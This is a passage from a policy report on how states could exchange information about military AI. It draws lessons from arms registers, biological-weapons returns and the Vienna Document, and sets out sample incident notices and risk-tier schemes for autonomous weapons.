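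The spending reports are older and had a more ambitious original purpose. In the 1970s, governments wanted comparable figures so that they could negotiate cuts in military budgets. The cuts never happened, and transparency gradually became the aim (UNODA, *Military Expenditure*). UNODA (2026) counts 66 reports in 2025, up from 58 in 2024. Governments can submit a detailed form, a simplified form or a single total, and those with no military spending can submit a nil report.

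The individual reports are uneven. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists the 62 received by July 2025. The United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom had not reported. Eight governments filed nil reports, which is plausible for Andorra or Iceland but not for Kuwait and Liberia, which have armed forces. Those two returns were either filing errors or false, and the UN published them unchanged. Australia used the detailed form, which has separate lines for aircraft, ships and missiles, but put its entire 14.1 billion Australian dollars of procurement under "other".

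Secrecy explains little of the low participation in the spending reports. SIPRI and UNODA have published a guide with sample reports for most UN members, which SIPRI's researchers prepared from budgets that governments had already made public. The reports give researchers official figures in a common format, but because the budgets are often already public, a rival's intelligence service probably learns very little from them.

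### Biological returns and the Soviet case

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole category of weapons but provides no inspectors. Instead, its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. The returns now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit, which has four staff, collects the returns.

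This is the only one of the five schemes in which reporting has clearly grown over the long run. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) gives 17 returns in 1987, 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The unit had received 108 by 12 September 2025 and expected a new record.

An increase in returns does not necessarily improve knowledge. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, a shortage of analysis, and restrictions on who can read many of them.

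The worst failure came at the start. The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 while thousands of its scientists were developing biological weapons, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments learned the scale of this work in 1989 from a defector, the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik, rather than from the returns. In 1991 the parties added a section on past weapons programmes, and in 1992 Russia used it to admit that an offensive programme had run from 1946 until March of that year. American officials have since complained that Russia's later returns don't establish whether it destroyed everything from that programme.

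A return can therefore be false for years without anyone being able to prove it from the return itself. The reporting still had some value, because it put the Soviet government's denials in writing, which made them harder to explain away, and the new section gave its successor a formal place to correct the record. Both effects depended on a defector and a change of regime.

### Missile launches and exercises

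A state that joins the Hague Code promises restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It also promises to declare its missile policy each year and to give notice before each missile test or space launch. The Code has no inspections and no secretariat of its own. Subscribers upload their documents to [a platform that Austria manages](EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium).

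The Code had 144 members by February 2020, up from 128 in 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nobody publishes a count of the notices members send. The practice nearly collapsed in 2008, when Russia stopped sending notices and complained that the United States was not sending any, but it recovered. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022), a network of research institutes, reports that giving notice of long-range missile tests and satellite launches has become general practice among members.

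China has never joined the Hague Code of Conduct, whose members agree to give notice of ballistic missile launches. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* recounts that China nevertheless warned Australia, Japan and New Zealand before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The US State Department complained that its notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail. China had no obligation to tell anyone, but it had its own reasons to give warning, since an unannounced missile over the ocean could look like an attack.

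The Vienna Document requires much more. According to the OSCE's summary, states exchange data every year on their manpower, major weapons, deployment plans and budgets, announce large exercises, and invite observers to some of them. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year, though it can keep inspectors out of sensitive areas. None of the other four schemes allows on-site visits by foreign officers.

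The Vienna Document's thresholds were easy to work around. A state must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops take part, and invite observers if at least 13,000 do. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise of 2017, but NATO governments believed the true number was far higher.

The exchange then failed when relations broke down. Mamul.am, an Armenian news site relaying the US Arms Control Association, reports that in 2021 Russia refused to explain its military activity near Ukraine's border, saying it was "not obliged" to. In early 2022 Russia stopped accepting inspections, citing the pandemic, and invaded Ukraine weeks later. By February 2023, 50 states had sent their yearly data and Russia had declined. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) still describes the document as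 applying to all 57 states. The text dates from 2011, and Graef (2025) has proposed that the OSCE reassess its rules on notifying and observing exercises.

The scheme did give Ukraine and its partners some warning when Russia refused to explain its troops, since a state with a harmless explanation would have lost little by offering one. But they could not make Russia answer, and the document gave them no way to act on its silence.

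### What kept states reporting

In early 2023, when relations with the United States were at a low point, Russia stopped sharing reports that described its forces. It suspended New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, and withheld its Vienna Document data. But it said it would keep warning Washington of individual ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

The difference is probably in what each report reveals. Data on troops and deployment plans show a state's capabilities and, to some degree, its intentions, which it wants to hide in wartime. A launch notice reveals almost nothing, because American satellites would see the launch anyway, and it protects the sender from having the launch misread.

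This applies only partly to software. Notice of a drone-swarm test near a border would protect the sender in the same way, but a rival would not see an update to targeting software and so could not misread it.

Short forms have helped less than one might expect. Governments can meet the request for spending data with a single number, and about a third send at least that much. The biological returns take far more work, yet their response rate is 60%. Letting governments reuse a report seems to have helped more. States that report under the Arms Trade Treaty can tick a box to let UNODA use the same report for the Register, and the share ticking it rose from 39% for 2021 to 59% for 2025. This probably explains some of the Register's recovery.

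The Arms Trade Treaty also allows a rare comparison between a legal duty to report and a request, because it covers nearly the same data as the UN Register. For 2017, 61% of the states bound by the treaty reported, compared with 25% of UN members for the Register. States that join a treaty are presumably keener on transparency to begin with, but 18 of them sent their data to the treaty's secretariat and never to the UN. A legal duty therefore seems to help, though more than a third of the states bound by the treaty did not report, and the Vienna Document had a higher reporting rate without one.

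For software, the length of the form is a minor problem compared with deciding what to count. A tank counts as one tank in every country, but a targeting program could be one system or forty modules, and each update could make it a new one. A similar problem already exists in the Register, which counts armed drones with combat aircraft and helicopters, so a drone that picks its own targets gets the same entry as one that a pilot flies. Nil reports would also go out of date quickly. A state that plans no arms trade for three years can file a single nil report to the Register for that period, but an army with no AI in January could be using a downloaded model by March.

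Domestic production is a bigger gap. Only four states reported to the Register in 2022 what they had bought from their own industry. Military software is often written domestically, like the work Sarvam has agreed to do for India's armed forces, and such software would never appear in a register of transfers. When a company sells a system to a foreign army, both governments could report the sale, and their reports could be checked against each other about as well as they are for tanks.

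A small permanent staff probably matters, but its effect can't be isolated from these examples. The biological returns have a dedicated unit and have grown in number. UNODA's staff send reminders and run training for the spending reports, yet the number of states reporting has stayed at around 60 in recent years. The Hague Code has managed with one willing government instead of a dedicated staff. A scheme covering software would need more staff support because definitions would have to be kept current as the technology changed. The parties to the biological convention have not revised their forms since 2011.

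Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state can restrict its report to other parties, and 22 of 63 reporting states had done so by August 2022. The other 41 reports were public, about as many as the Register had. Privacy probably brought in some governments that would otherwise not have reported, but the public learned no more than before. Wezeman could find the mismatches in the Register only because anyone can read it. Details of how military software works would help an enemy defeat it, so an exchange on AI would have to keep more of its content private than the Register does, and would lose much of this outside scrutiny.

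### What a missing or false return tells others

Suppose 10 states in 100 are hiding something, and half of those decline to report. If 90% of the 90 honest states report, 9 honest states are silent along with 5 that have something to hide, so a silent state has a 36% chance of being a hider. If only 40% of the honest states report, 54 of them are silent. The chance falls to 5 in 59, or about 8%, which is slightly lower than before anyone reported. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

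A refusal to report is conspicuous when nearly every state reports, as Russia's was under the Vienna Document. If most states don't report, as is roughly the case with the Register, a state with something to hide can join them. Members would therefore learn more from an exchange among ten states with large AI programmes that all report every year than from a global one with 60 reports, even though the global one would look more impressive.

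This lesson applies to software almost unchanged, because it depends on who reports, not on what they report. The lesson about false returns also applies, and the problem is worse because false returns about software would be harder to detect. Investigators who suspected a Soviet biological programme could look for fermenters, test ranges and unexplained outbreaks, yet it still took a defector to convince them. A targeting program would leave them little to check outside the computer that runs it, apart from the people who wrote it and the strikes it recommended.

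## Designing an exchange of information on military AI

In the Hindu piece, "data sharing" means that governments tell each other about their AI programmes. Allies also share data in the literal sense, by pooling the recordings they use to train their models, as Ukraine and the United Kingdom arranged to do in 2026.

Pooling mainly makes weapons better. A vision model learns to recognise a tank from thousands of images in which someone has marked the tanks, and Ukraine's drones have filmed Russian vehicles under nets, in snow and from angles that no test range offers. A British company that trains a model on such footage will probably get one that finds Russian tanks more often. Russia learns nothing from this about when Britain would use the weapon or how well British officers control it, and it has a new reason to worry. Rivals could hardly pool this kind of data with each other, because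 each would be teaching the other's weapons to recognise its own vehicles. (They might pool images of hospitals and ambulances, which nobody should attack, though an army could also use these to disguise its trucks.)

An exchange to build confidence between rivals has to consist of statements about their military AI programmes. A government can make some of these statements at almost no risk, but others would help an enemy defeat its weapons.

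### What states could tell each other

The table lists information from least to most sensitive. The last column is a guess based on what governments have said and done.

| Information | What others gain | What it may expose | Who would probably take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National policies | a standard to hold the state to | almost nothing | most states |
| Weapons review procedures | evidence that lawyers check new weapons | little, unless the state shares actual reviews | states that already conduct reviews |
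| Testing methods | ideas for better testing | which conditions worry the testers | most large military powers, in general terms |
| Notice of exercises | fewer false alarms | time, place and rough scale | rivals whose forces meet |
| Accident reports | a way to tell a malfunction from an attack | a weakness, and where the system was | rivals, when the other side saw the accident anyway |
| Performance data | evidence of how reliable a system is | the conditions in which it fails | close allies |

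Governments already publish policies on military AI, and about 30 countries sent their views for the UN Secretary-General's report on the subject, according to NDTV. Officials who want more caution can cite published principles in arguments within their own government, as *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out. As a signal to rivals, though, the principles are as weak as any other promise with nothing to back it up.

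Weapons reviews offer somewhat better evidence. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is legal. The United States and India are not parties, though the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy. CNAS notes that the United States urges other states to review their weapons strictly but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. This is understandable, because a review describes what the weapon is for and what it does to its targets.

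The procedure alone can still be informative. The most useful question is probably whether a software update triggers a new review. If it does not, the state's lawyers may never have looked at the version in service.

Several governments that stayed out of Pathways to Action have shown interest in exchanging information on testing methods. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the Geneva talks, supports the "voluntary exchange of best practices and technical risk assessments among states". *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings exchange between American and Chinese experts, includes a response to Sisson by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence. Kahl suggests that Washington and Beijing exchange their testing principles and document their processes, "not code". Cai Cuihong of Fudan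 University also wants a reciprocal exchange on evaluation methods and incident reporting, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

The main objection to sharing testing methods is that a rival who tests better will have weapons that work better. CNAS raises this objection without resolving it, saying that a state must weigh the danger of effective enemy AI against that of unsafe enemy AI. A rough calculation shows that the answer depends on the existing risk of war and how far better testing reduces it. Suppose two neighbours have a 2% chance of war each year, the war would kill 10,000 people, and the rival's better-tested weapons would add 300 deaths. Sharing then adds 6 expected deaths a year. If fewer malfunctions cut the chance of war from 2% to 1.9%, sharing also prevents 10. But if the chance of war is already 10% for other reasons, and better testing still lowers it by only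 0.1 points, sharing adds 30 expected deaths and prevents 10. Sharing therefore makes sense for rivals who meet often and rarely fight, and much less sense for states on the brink of war.

Notice of exercises is easier. Kahl proposes that each side announce peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems in advance, and afterwards tell the other what it learned about safety. Radar and satellites would often detect the exercises anyway. A threshold based on the number of drones would be as easy to work around as the Vienna Document's troop thresholds. States could instead give notice of any exercise with autonomous systems within, say, 50 kilometres of a border or disputed line, since location is harder to misrepresent. Where the border is in dispute, as between India and China, the text would need to say that a notice does not affect anyone's claim.

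CNAS also considers having militaries mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. This would give information when it is most useful, but paint cannot show that an operator has changed a drone's mode in flight. Operators have also misunderstood the modes of their own systems, so a foreign pilot may well misinterpret a coloured light.

Accident reports are more sensitive. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants in the Brookings exchange, recommends logging every case in which a military AI system behaves very differently from what its users expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target or a missile defence system failing to recognise an incoming threat. A state should record both kinds of failure for itself. Sharing the drone report could reassure a rival, especially if the drone had come close to the rival's forces, but sharing the missile defence report would show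 the rival how to get a missile through.

### Why good evidence is dangerous to share

Performance data, such as the results of testing a drone's software on 10,000 images of tanks, would be the best evidence of whether a system is safe. It would also be the most useful information to an enemy.

| Conditions | Images | Tanks found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open ground | 8,000 | 7,920 | 99% |
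| Woodland | 1,500 | 1,350 | 90% |
| Under heat-blocking nets | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,470 | 94.7% |

A rival learns little from the overall figure of 94.7%, because it depends on the mix of images. The breakdown is more useful to the rival because it shows that nets hide many tanks from the software. If the rival then puts every tank under a net, the software finds only 40% of them, and the published 94.7% no longer holds. Kahl argues more generally that the openness needed to build confidence in military AI may create security weaknesses and fears of espionage, which could keep one or both sides from joining.

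The conflict is less severe than this example suggests, because a rival wants to know how often the drone would attack a bus, or fire on a border patrol in peacetime, and doesn't need to know how well it finds tanks. A state can publish its rate of wrongful attacks and keep its rate of missed targets secret. Some risk remains, since separate rates for each type of vehicle would show an enemy which ones the software reliably ignores, and so how to disguise its own. The state should therefore publish one overall rate. The rival would also have to take the figure on trust, because the state chose the test images.

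One remedy is to share methods without results. A state could publish the pass mark a system must meet before it enters service, the number of trials and the office that signs the approval. Demonstrating a pass mark of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, by the rule applied earlier to warning software. A state that declares this pass mark together with 200 trials shows that its testing can't support the claim, without revealing anything about nets.

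Small groups can share more detail because fewer governments can leak it. If each government that receives a file has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 14% with three recipients and 64% with twenty. But states tend to form small groups with their friends, who need the least reassurance. Even a small group has to settle for sharing less sensitive material if it includes a rival.

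States could also send their reports to an intermediary. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and its staff remove identifying details before publishing the reports. An institute could do the same for military AI accidents and publish only the patterns. Anonymity would be much harder to protect, though. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but if only a handful of armies fly drone swarms and one swarm has crashed in public, readers will know which army sent the report.

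The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an obvious candidate to act as intermediary. It already runs a project on confidence-building measures for AI, which began by mapping the risks. The resulting report, Puscas's *AI and International Security*, separates failures of the technology (safety faults, cyberattacks, and errors in how people and machines work together) from dangers to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). The report does not propose measures, but its categories would serve well as the list of causes on an accident form. Trust may be a problem, because the funders that Puscas thanks are the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft, and officials in Moscow or Beijing might want a broader list before they treated the institute as neutral. An intermediary that held real performance data would also attract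 intelligence services, so it should probably hold only accident reports.

### What already exists to build on

The national security exception in Pathways to Action's paragraph on exchanging information lets each state decide alone what to withhold, and no state has to disclose that it has withheld anything. Drafters could keep the exception but ask states to mark such items as "withheld", so that others can tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

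The United States, China and India did not endorse the A Coruña text, so it is an awkward base for a scheme that needs all three. The UN may suit them better. UN member states held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). India co-sponsored the meeting and presented its framework for trustworthy military AI as something that could inform wider talks. According to NDTV, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh also warned that the growing number of parallel processes carries a "real risk of fragmentation". A common form at the UN, with fuller exchanges between pairs of rivals, would be more consistent with that warning than an Indian proposal for another forum.

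India also expects developers of military AI to disclose known biases to the government, a domestic practice that the exchange could use. Such a bias might be that software for spotting intruders works well on the plains of Punjab, where its developers filmed their training footage, but badly in the mountains of Ladakh.

This rule may not be enforceable. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, writes that the country's defence AI governance "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and relies on internal practice, so a company that failed to report biases might face no consequences. The government should keep the reported biases confidential because they reveal weaknesses in its systems. But a state could tell others that the duty to report exists, whether it has legal force and what share of its systems it covers. Other governments would then know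 that someone outside the company has seen the list of biases.

### Warning a rival about an accident

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan's Punjab province. The missile was unarmed and nobody died. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced the crash, and Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armies. No AI caused the launch, but if an autonomous drone strayed across a border, the other country would also have to work out whether the crossing was intentional.

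The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for such cases. After talks in New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

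Most of that was still undecided in November. Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's words suggest a channel mainly for incidents with advanced AI models, and it is unclear whether it would cover a drone that runs much simpler software.

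Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious network activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A caller could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the idea.

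Existing hotlines between the United States and China have a discouraging record. China did not answer American calls after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, and it did not use the defence line during the balloon incident of 2023. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that Chinese officials will not talk to Washington until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

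Other channels work better outside a crisis. The two militaries' crisis communication group met on 2 and 3 November 2026, and their maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks, which would agree definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A more modest 2024 proposal in Lawfare is for an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines of communication.

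If officials can't speak until their leaders have decided what to say, the first contact should be a written notice rather than a conversation. The sender can explain at once, and the receiver can read the notice without committing to anything. The United States and Russia already send each other launch notices this way, through centres that use a fixed message format. Both sides would also need a way to authenticate the message, because AI can now fake a voice or document well enough to report an accident that never happened.

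States would still have to agree on when to send one. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. For military systems, a short list would do as a start. A state would send a notice when one of its AI-enabled systems, without an order to do so,

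- releases a weapon outside a test range
- enters another state's territory, airspace or territorial waters
- interferes with another state's military network
- stops responding to its operators while it can still reach another state's forces

### Two sample forms

Suppose that at 05:52 on 14 March 2027 an armed surveillance drone belonging to Country A crosses into Country B. It has lost its radio link and satellite positioning and is navigating by matching the ground below to a stored map. Snow has made two valleys look alike to the software, and the drone follows the wrong one. It crashes 11 kilometres inside Country B, near a radar station.

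Country A sends a first notice within an hour and a fuller one within 30 days. Both go only to Country B.

| Incident notice | First notice, 06:40 the same day | Follow-up, 12 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Armed surveillance drone crossed your border at about 05:52 and has probably crashed | Confirmed |
| Ordered by anyone? | No | No |
| Weapons | Two missiles on board. Please treat them as live | Neither released |
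| Could it fire without an operator? | No | No |
| Continuing danger | None known. We have ordered all drones of this type near the border to land | None |
| Cause | Under investigation | Safety fault: the software misjudged its position after losing satellite signals. No sign of a cyberattack |
| Action taken | Flights suspended | Type stays 40 km from the border until it passes a new navigation test |
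| Withheld | Nothing yet | Details of the conditions that caused the error |
| Next message | 12:00 today | Meeting proposed for May |

At 150 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 11 kilometres in a little over four minutes, so no notice could have arrived before it did. Country B's air defence crews would have to decide whether to shoot it down without any help from Country A, and the notice can affect only what their government does next. The notice includes a line on whether the drone could fire without an operator to inform the government's decision, because a drone that chose its own targets next to a radar station would look much more like the start of an attack.

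Country A leaves the part about snow out of the notice. This gives it only limited protection, because Country B has the wreck and its engineers may work out the fault themselves. But third countries don't have the wreck, which is a good reason to keep the notice bilateral.

Country B can't confirm that the flight was an accident, because a government could send a drone to look at a radar station on purpose and then file the same notice. The promise to keep that type of drone 40 kilometres from the border helps because Country B can check it on its own radar, and because Country A would have to give up its patrols along the border to cover for a spy mission. Country B could also judge by repetition, since one drone lost in the snow is believable but three in the same year, each near a different radar station, would not be.

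The annual return goes to every participating state. Country A files its return for 2027 the following spring:

| Annual return | Entry for 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Policy on military AI | Directive of 2025, public. No change |
| 2. Contact point | Ministry of Defence duty office, staffed day and night |
| 3. Kinds of use in service | Maintenance, intelligence analysis, navigation, decision support for targeting |
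| 4. Weapons that select and engage targets | Withheld |
| 5. Weapons reviews | Required for new weapons and for updates that change how a weapon selects targets. Six completed, two of them for updates |
| 6. Testing before use | By a unit separate from the developer. Pass mark for weapons: no wrongful attack in 3,000 trials |
| 7. Duty on developers to disclose known biases | Yes, by contract |
| 8. Exercises with autonomous systems | Three notified in 2027, two planned for 2028 |
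| 9. Incidents | One. Drone crossed a border on 14 March. State concerned notified after 48 minutes |

States report kinds of use rather than numbers of systems, because nobody has a reliable way to count software. The return also omits programmes under development, which the Hindu piece would include. The omission makes it less informative about the future, but keeps it to uses and procedures rather than the technology itself, a distinction India has insisted on in its own statements.

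Item 4 is the hardest to fill in honestly. A state with no such weapons would write "none", so an answer of "withheld" suggests that a state has them, and Country A might be tempted to write "none" as well. Allowing "withheld" at least gives it an alternative to lying. If governments found even that too revealing, the drafters could drop item 4 and keep the other eight, from which a rival could still learn whom to call and whether anyone tests the software before it flies.

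## Building a risk hierarchy: what to classify and by which criteria

The sample annual return lists four kinds of military AI in service: maintenance, intelligence analysis, navigation, and decision support for targeting. It doesn't rank them, so a rival has to guess which ones the state treats most carefully. A risk hierarchy would supply the ranking, but states have never agreed on one. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, lists the lack of a universally accepted risk framework among the gaps in the governance of military AI.

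The drafter of a risk hierarchy has to decide what to classify, which criteria to use, how many tiers to have, what moves a use from one tier to another, and who classifies each use.

### A model, a system or a use

A hierarchy could sort models (pieces of trained software), systems (the equipment that runs them) or uses (a system doing a particular job in particular conditions).

Models are the worst thing to classify, because the same image-recognition model can count trucks in an army's own depot or guide a missile. Ranking models by their most dangerous use would put most vision software in the top tier, while ranking them by their most common use would put most of it at the bottom. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should try to regulate "AI" as such, because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They want debates to focus on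 specific types of system and what armed forces do with them. Even a single product can be hard to label. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which they describe, takes in satellite images, radar data and social media posts, and combines image recognition, language processing and alerts based on fixed rules.

Systems are easier to classify because each has a name, a manual and a budget, and lawyers already review weapons one system at a time. But a system can change category during a battle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the American Patriot air defence system. In manual mode it is decision support, because an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode it engages by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

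Classifying uses avoids this problem, but a drone may fly thousands of missions, and officials have to decide whether to buy it years before the first one. Rivals can also see the drone more easily than how its owner uses it.

The best approach is probably to classify twice. A state would give each system a provisional tier when it buys it, based on the system's most autonomous mode. It would then classify each type of use, such as "automatic mode, at sea, against missiles", before authorising it. The provisional tier would fit the text that experts in Geneva adopted in September 2026, which also depends on what a weapon can do.

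Like the sample nuclear clause, the tiers for weapons should apply whether or not a weapon uses AI. Blanchard and Bruun note that people sometimes count even landmines as autonomous weapons. If the top tiers covered only AI, a state could escape them by writing its targeting software without AI, even if the result were cruder and more dangerous.

### The five-tier model

The most developed public proposal is a five-tier hierarchy devised by R.S. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army's Corps of Signals. Experts from several countries, with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapon design and law, then refined it in a series of Track II dialogues, which are informal talks among people who do not speak for their governments. Panwar, Jack Shanahan and three colleagues presented the hierarchy at the REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023. A year later, Shanahan's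 *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* set out the version below. He had found no formal risk framework of this kind in the United States or internationally.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Weapons of excessive risk | weapons that most states think nobody should use or even develop, for a time or permanently | AI that replaces human judgement in authorising or launching a nuclear weapon |
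| 2. High-risk weapons | permitted weapons that need the strictest precautions | a fully autonomous lethal weapon that makes its own engagement decisions |
| 3. Medium-risk weapons | permitted weapons that need less strict precautions | a purely defensive autonomous system |
| 4. Critical decision support | software with a direct connection to fighting | a generative model that plans attack options |
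| 5. Non-critical decision support | software with no such connection | personnel or finance software |

The model begins by asking whether something is a weapon or decision support. Weapons go into the first three levels and decision support into the last two. Several criteria then sort the weapons:

| Criterion | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | remotely controlled, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or fully autonomous and learning in use |
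| Lethality | non-lethal or lethal |
| Purpose | mainly defensive or mainly offensive |
| Reversibility | effects that someone can undo, or permanent ones |
| Destructive potential | non-nuclear or nuclear |
| Where the engagement decision is made | on the weapon itself, elsewhere in a network, or within a swarm |

Learning in use gets special treatment because it makes earlier testing unreliable. A weapon that adjusts its targeting based on what it encounters in battle may no longer behave as it did when testers approved it. Shanahan says that Level 1 could include lethal autonomous weapons that learn in this way, select targets unpredictably and allow no human intervention. A weapon whose software updates are tested before they are installed raises much less concern.

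The last criterion has no obvious order of risk. A self-contained weapon can travel far from anyone able to stop it. In a network, a sensor, a computer and a launcher may be hundreds of kilometres apart, and an error in one can spread to the others. Swarms can behave in ways that nobody programmed, because each drone reacts to its neighbours.

Shanahan also considers how predictable, reliable, explainable and free of bias a weapon is. Unlike the criteria in the table, these qualities can be improved by engineers. Testing does not make a warhead less lethal, but good testing could reasonably move a weapon from high risk to medium.

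Shanahan knew of no system in Level 1, the top tier, in service or under development anywhere. States could therefore agree on that tier without giving anything up, but it would only prevent future weapons. Panwar's version of the model also puts fully autonomous weapons that seek out people in the top tier. Shanahan does not, and writes that other autonomous systems, including lethal ones, would normally go into the two levels below.

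Adding these weapons to Level 1 would bring it close to the prohibitions that the Red Cross wants in a treaty. Without them, Level 1 contains little that any government openly wants to build. Takshashila's brief, which sorts swarms and nuclear weapons much as Panwar does, goes further and puts all lethal fully autonomous weapons in its top tier. The three hierarchies are closely related but disagree about the most disputed weapons.

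Purpose is probably the weakest criterion. Shanahan would normally place every purely defensive autonomous system at medium risk. That makes sense for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open water, since few civilians are nearby. But Patriot batteries are defensive too, and in 2003 they shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three friendly airmen. An air defence system near a civilian flight path could kill many more people. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes the opposing view that oversight should depend on a system's technical behaviour, not its intent. A drafter could replace "defensive" with an observable criterion, such as "attacks only objects approaching a protected site faster than any civilian aircraft flies".

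### Combining the criteria

The six criteria allow 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations. Negotiators could not discuss each one, so they need a rule for combining the criteria.

Averaging the scores for each criterion gives bad results, although it seems fair. In an example with invented scores, a machine that would launch nuclear missiles in retaliation and an anti-tank drone that learns in use each score from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on every criterion.

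| Criterion | Automatic nuclear retaliation | Anti-tank drone that learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Learning in use | 1 | 3 |
| Lethality | 3 | 3 |
| Offensive purpose | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversible effects | 3 | 3 |
| Destructive potential | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The drone ranks as the greater risk because the nuclear machine is defensive and doesn't learn. Giving destructive potential more weight would correct this ranking, but negotiators would then argue over the weights, and another system would probably produce a different absurd result.

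A better rule lets one criterion decide the tier on its own. Anything that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision goes in the top tier, whatever its other scores. Shanahan's model mostly works this way, and the rule is easier to explain to a minister or an officer.

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China apparently meant that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. On that reading, a state could build a lethal, indiscriminate weapon that learns in use and keep it out of the forbidden category by fitting an off switch. A drafter who takes features from the Chinese list should therefore join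 them with "or" wherever one alone should make a weapon unacceptable.

A tier is useful only if its duties differ from those of the other tiers. Each extra tier adds a boundary, and states will argue about the systems nearest to it. Takshashila has three tiers for weapons alone, and Shanahan has five for weapons and software. Four is probably enough if the top tier means "do not build", the bottom tier means "no special duties", and the two between them require different levels of precaution.

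### Judging the situation as well as the weapon

Most of these criteria describe the weapon, and only a few of Shanahan's context factors concern the place where an army uses it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in 2025, start from the situation instead. They borrow a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists face a similar problem, since the harm a storm does depends on who lives in its path and how well they have prepared. It has four parts:

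- **Hazard** is the source of harm. For an autonomous weapon this includes its level of autonomy, its ability to adapt, its range and its payload. A cluster munition makes the same drone more dangerous.
- **Exposure** is everything within reach, including civilians, soldiers, power stations and groundwater.
- **Vulnerability** is how badly those things would suffer. Soldiers with poor training on the weapon are more vulnerable, and so are people who cannot leave the area or who depend on medical equipment that needs electricity.
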